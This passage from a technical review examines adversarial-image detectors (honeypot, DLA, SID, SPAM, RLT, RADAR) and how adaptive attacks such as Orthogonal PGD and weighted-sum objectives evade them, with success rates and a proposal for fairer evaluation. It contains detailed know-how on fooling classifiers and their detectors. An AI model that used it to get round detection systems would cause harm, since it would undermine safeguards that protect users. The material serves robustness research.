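For example, let c = (2, 0) and d = (1, 1). The part to remove is (1, 1), which leaves (1, −1). A step in this direction still moves the picture towards the wrong label and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged. In the earlier illustration with straight boundaries, the attacker's best route was also perpendicular to the detector's gradient. Orthogonal PGD recomputes the direction at every step, so it can follow curved boundaries.

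Bryniarski and colleagues used these attacks on four detectors that nobody had broken:

- The honeypot defence trains weaknesses into the classifier on purpose and looks for the activations that they produce when an attack exploits them.
- DLA is a second network that reads the classifier's activations, much like the subnetwork of Metzen and colleagues.
- SID compares the classifier's answer with that of a similar network that processes a transformed version of the picture.
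- SPAM, a method from the search for hidden messages in images, looks at differences between neighbouring pixels.

The designers' own results implied that at most 13% of attacks would succeed against any of the detectors with changes of up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness steps. At that limit and a false positive rate of 5%, the better of the two new attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, every attack succeeded. These were targeted attacks with a randomly chosen wrong label, which are harder than attacks that accept any wrong label. The honeypot and DLA designers confirmed that the altered pictures fooled their systems.

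SPAM rounds the pixel differences before counting them, so its true gradient is useless for an attack. The researchers replaced the rounded counts with a smooth approximation and used its gradient instead, and the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time at the smaller budget. They also replaced the original detector's final stage with a small neural network, so this result applies more to the pixel statistics than to the exact published system.

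Neither attack is always stronger. Against DLA at the smaller budget, Orthogonal PGD succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 83% for the selective version. An evaluator who had run only Orthogonal PGD would have credited DLA with stopping 63% of attacks instead of 17%, which supports Bryniarski and colleagues' warning against applying their method blindly.

### A detector based on inconsistent layers

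Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, tested their detector with Orthogonal PGD. They start from the idea that an adversarial change often grows sharply at a few points in the network instead of evenly from layer to layer. They measured how much the difference between each clean picture and its attacked version grew from one layer to the next. At some point in the network, this growth exceeded the normal range for harmless changes, such as cropping, in 87.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly changed ones. The attacks in this measurement were static, so the result doesn't show that an attacker has to cause such a jump.

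A detector in use has only one picture and no clean original for comparison, so Yun and colleagues train small recovery networks on clean pictures. Each one reconstructs an earlier layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack disturbs the activations partway through the classifier, the reconstructions should go wrong there. With n reconstructed layers, the recovery score is

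(log n − H) · log(average error)

H is the entropy of the errors' distribution over the layers, and its maximum, log n, occurs when all the errors are equal. The score therefore depends on both the size of the errors and how concentrated they are in a few layers.

A second score covers the classifier's output. The detector applies a few transformations to the picture and compares how much the classifier's prediction and inner activations change. These transformations are trained on clean pictures to disturb the activations while keeping the prediction stable. A picture whose prediction changes easily gets a high score.

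The final detector, RLT, measures how many standard deviations each of the two scores lies from its average on clean pictures, then adds the squares. Distances of 2 and 0.5, for example, give a total of 4.25. Squaring also flags unusually low scores, so an attacker has to give the altered picture scores typical of a clean one, rather than just push both as low as possible.

### Robust accuracy at two false positive rates

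On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness steps, RLT had a robust accuracy under Orthogonal PGD of 33.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, and 80.8% at a rate of 50%. Yun and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of pictures for which the attack fails to produce a wrong label that the detector accepts, counting only pictures that the classifier labels correctly when clean. Clean pictures that the detector rejects don't lower robust accuracy.

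The figure at 5% describes a system someone might use, and about two out of three attacks on it succeed. The detector still does much better than rejecting 5% of pictures at random.

At 50%, the threshold is the median score of clean pictures, so the 80.8% means that most attacked pictures either score above that median or keep their correct label. RLT's score still contains information about the attack, which could be useful if combined with other evidence. But a system that rejects half of all clean pictures is of little use, so 80.8% doesn't measure practical protection.

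The difference between the two settings could nearly disappear if rejecting a clean picture counts as a failure, as it does in robust accuracy with detection. At a false positive rate of 50%, that measure can't be much above 50%, and it could be as low as about 31%, depending on how many of the rejected clean pictures are also ones that resist attack. At 5%, it lies between about 29% and 34%, so rejecting ten times as many clean pictures might gain nothing.

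### Attacks on the right and wrong score

Yun and colleagues also ran a weighted-sum attack on the final RLT score, which reduced robust accuracy to between 20.7% and 23.4% at a false positive rate of 5%. So Orthogonal PGD, which was meant to improve on weighted sums, was the weaker attack here. The researchers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the detector's score. The attack grew stronger as the weight increased, so a weight above 1 might have lowered the accuracy further.

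They also measured how the two goals conflict. On pictures that already fooled the classifier, making the label more wrong usually made the recovery score more unusual. The median cosine between the two directions was 0.76, which in the straight-boundary illustration would make the attacker's shortest change about 1.5 times as long. On clean pictures, the median was only 0.03. The conflict therefore appears mainly after the attack has changed the picture, which is one reason a weight that suits the start of a search may not suit its end.

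In another experiment, attacking the wrong score made a detector look more robust than it was. The detector used only the output score, and at a false positive rate of 50%, its robust accuracy appeared to be 64.5% when the attack targeted the recovery score. When the attack targeted the output score, robust accuracy fell to 46.5%, below what random rejection would achieve.

The choice of attack even changed whether combining RLT's two component scores helped. Under Orthogonal PGD, RLT had a robust accuracy of 80.8% at a false positive rate of 50%, while neither score alone exceeded 57%. Under the weighted-sum attack, the recovery score alone reached 75.6% and RLT only 68.5%.

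As a check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues also tested RLT against SimBA, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. RLT's robust accuracy was 97.6%. But the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, so the test can't show whether the detector's gradients mislead an attacker.

Yun and colleagues obtained their highest adaptive result by combining RLT with an adversarially trained classifier. Under the weighted-sum attack, robust accuracy was about 93% at a false positive rate of 5%. For comparison, the most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard resists attack on about 80% of the pictures it labels correctly when clean. To raise 80% to 93%, a detector would have to stop about two-thirds of the attacks that fool the classifier. That could happen because a robust classifier leaves the attacker less of the budget for evading the detector. Still,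 this result most needs an outside test.

### The transport-dynamics detector

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, report that their detection rate dropped to 85% at worst under adaptive attack, still much higher than RLT's 33.7%. Their detector treats a residual network as a path along which each block moves the picture a little further. It records the size of each move and its angle to a fixed direction. A random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, then classifies the picture using these measurements.

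Karkar and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Both started from pictures that fooled the classifier but were caught by the detector. The first attack used HopSkipJump, which relies only on a system's final answers, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. On an ordinary network, 16.5% of the pictures then evaded the detector while still fooling the classifier. On a network trained to move clean pictures as little as possible, only 6.8% did.

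The second attack searched for a set of detector inputs that the random forest would accept, then altered the picture to produce them. It succeeded for 14% of pictures on the specially trained network, which is the source of the 85% figure. On the ordinary network, the first attack had already reduced the detection rate to about 82%.

Both attacks are weaker than those on RLT. HopSkipJump doesn't use the classifier's gradients, although the attacker had access to them. The second attack chooses its target numbers before testing whether any similar picture could produce them, so it can fail even when many other targets would have worked. The forest's input numbers are differentiable with respect to the picture, so an attacker could train a smooth network to imitate the forest and follow gradients back to the picture, much as Hashemi and colleagues did with SafetyNet.

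Karkar and colleagues also use a different measure, the share of adversarial examples that their detector catches, and their attacks have no fixed limit on the size of the change. Their higher figure is therefore no reason to think that their detector is stronger than RLT.

### A detector trained on Orthogonal PGD

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report nearly perfect detection under Orthogonal PGD. Their method, RADAR, starts with a full-size neural detector trained on static attacks, then trains it further on new pictures that Orthogonal PGD makes against the classifier and the current detector.

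Before this second stage, most of the detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 against static PGD and 0.00 against Orthogonal PGD, with changes of up to 16 brightness steps. An AUROC of 0 means that the detector rated every attacked picture as cleaner than every clean one. After the second stage, every detector tested had an AUROC of at least 0.94, and on CIFAR-10 at most 6% of adaptive attacks succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%.

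One of these systems would have a robust accuracy with detection of about 89% at 16 steps. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies that a slow classifier exists with the same accuracy at 8 steps. No classifier on the leaderboard exceeds 75.28% at 8 steps.

Lapid and colleagues also found that detection generally improved as the budget grew. In tests with several budgets, Orthogonal PGD succeeded up to 17% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Detection can't improve with budget against the strongest possible attack, since an attacker with a large budget can still make a small change. Orthogonal PGD probably used its larger budget badly and missed smaller changes that would have worked.

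The step size may have contributed. Their static attack changed each pixel value by 0.03 per step, almost half the budget. If Orthogonal PGD took steps of the same size, the detector may have learned to recognise coarse noise, as one of Yin and colleagues' detectors seems to have done.

After training, the attack's loss also leveled off early and stayed much higher than before. Lapid and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but an attack that gets stuck produces the same loss curve. RADAR's detectors may well be harder to fool than the originals, though the tests can't show by how much.

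### Results under adaptive attack

The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed, either because the detector rejected the picture or because the classifier still labelled it correctly. The figure for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier is instead a detection rate at a false positive rate of about 5.5%. BEYOND is a 2024 detector that uses a large separate network to check whether a picture and altered copies of it look alike.

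| Detector | Data set | Largest change per pixel value | Adaptive attack | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Orthogonal PGD | 0 | 8 |
| DLA | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Selective PGD | 0 | 14 |
| SID | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Orthogonal PGD | 0 | 2 |
| SPAM | ImageNet | 8 steps | Orthogonal PGD | 0 | 38 |
| BEYOND | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Orthogonal PGD | 14 | 48 |
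| RLT | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Orthogonal PGD | 34 | 81 |
| RLT | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Weighted sum | 21–23 | 69–75 |
| RLT with a robust classifier | CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Weighted sum | 93–94 | 96–97 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier (2026) | CIFAR-10 | about 8 steps | Aimed at both networks | 43 | – |
| RADAR | CIFAR-10 | 16 steps | Orthogonal PGD | 95–100 | – |

At a false positive rate of 50%, the first five detectors did worse than random rejection, so the attacks had made most pictures look cleaner than a typical clean one. RLT did better than random rejection under both attacks, which is some evidence that it is stronger than the older detectors. The first four detectors faced only targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out, yet at a false positive rate of 5% they stopped none of them.

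But outsiders tried to break the first four detectors, whereas the figures for RLT, the verifier and RADAR come only from their own designers. A ranking at one budget also may not hold at another. At the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND stopped 88% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 75% for RLT.

### Separating a stronger detector from a weaker test

A fair comparison would put old and new detectors on the same classifier and set each threshold to reject the same share of clean pictures, either 1% or 5%. It would test every detector against the same attacks: Selective PGD, Orthogonal PGD, weighted sums with the weight tuned for each picture, and attacks that imitate the activations of clean pictures. For a detector without usable gradients, the attacker would also train a smooth imitation of it. A picture would count as safe only if all the attacks failed on it, so one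 badly chosen objective couldn't make a detector look stronger than it is.

The collection should include detectors that researchers have already broken, such as DLA and SID. If the attacks fail to break those again, they are too weak to test newer detectors. The evaluators should also raise the attack budget gradually and check that the attacks' success rate never falls. This check would have exposed the problem in RADAR's results.

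They would then keep increasing the number of steps and random restarts. If RLT's 21% falls towards zero as the search gets longer, its advantage over the older detectors came mostly from a weaker test. If it levels off well above the older detectors' figures, and people who didn't design RLT can't lower it with their own attacks, the detector is probably stronger.
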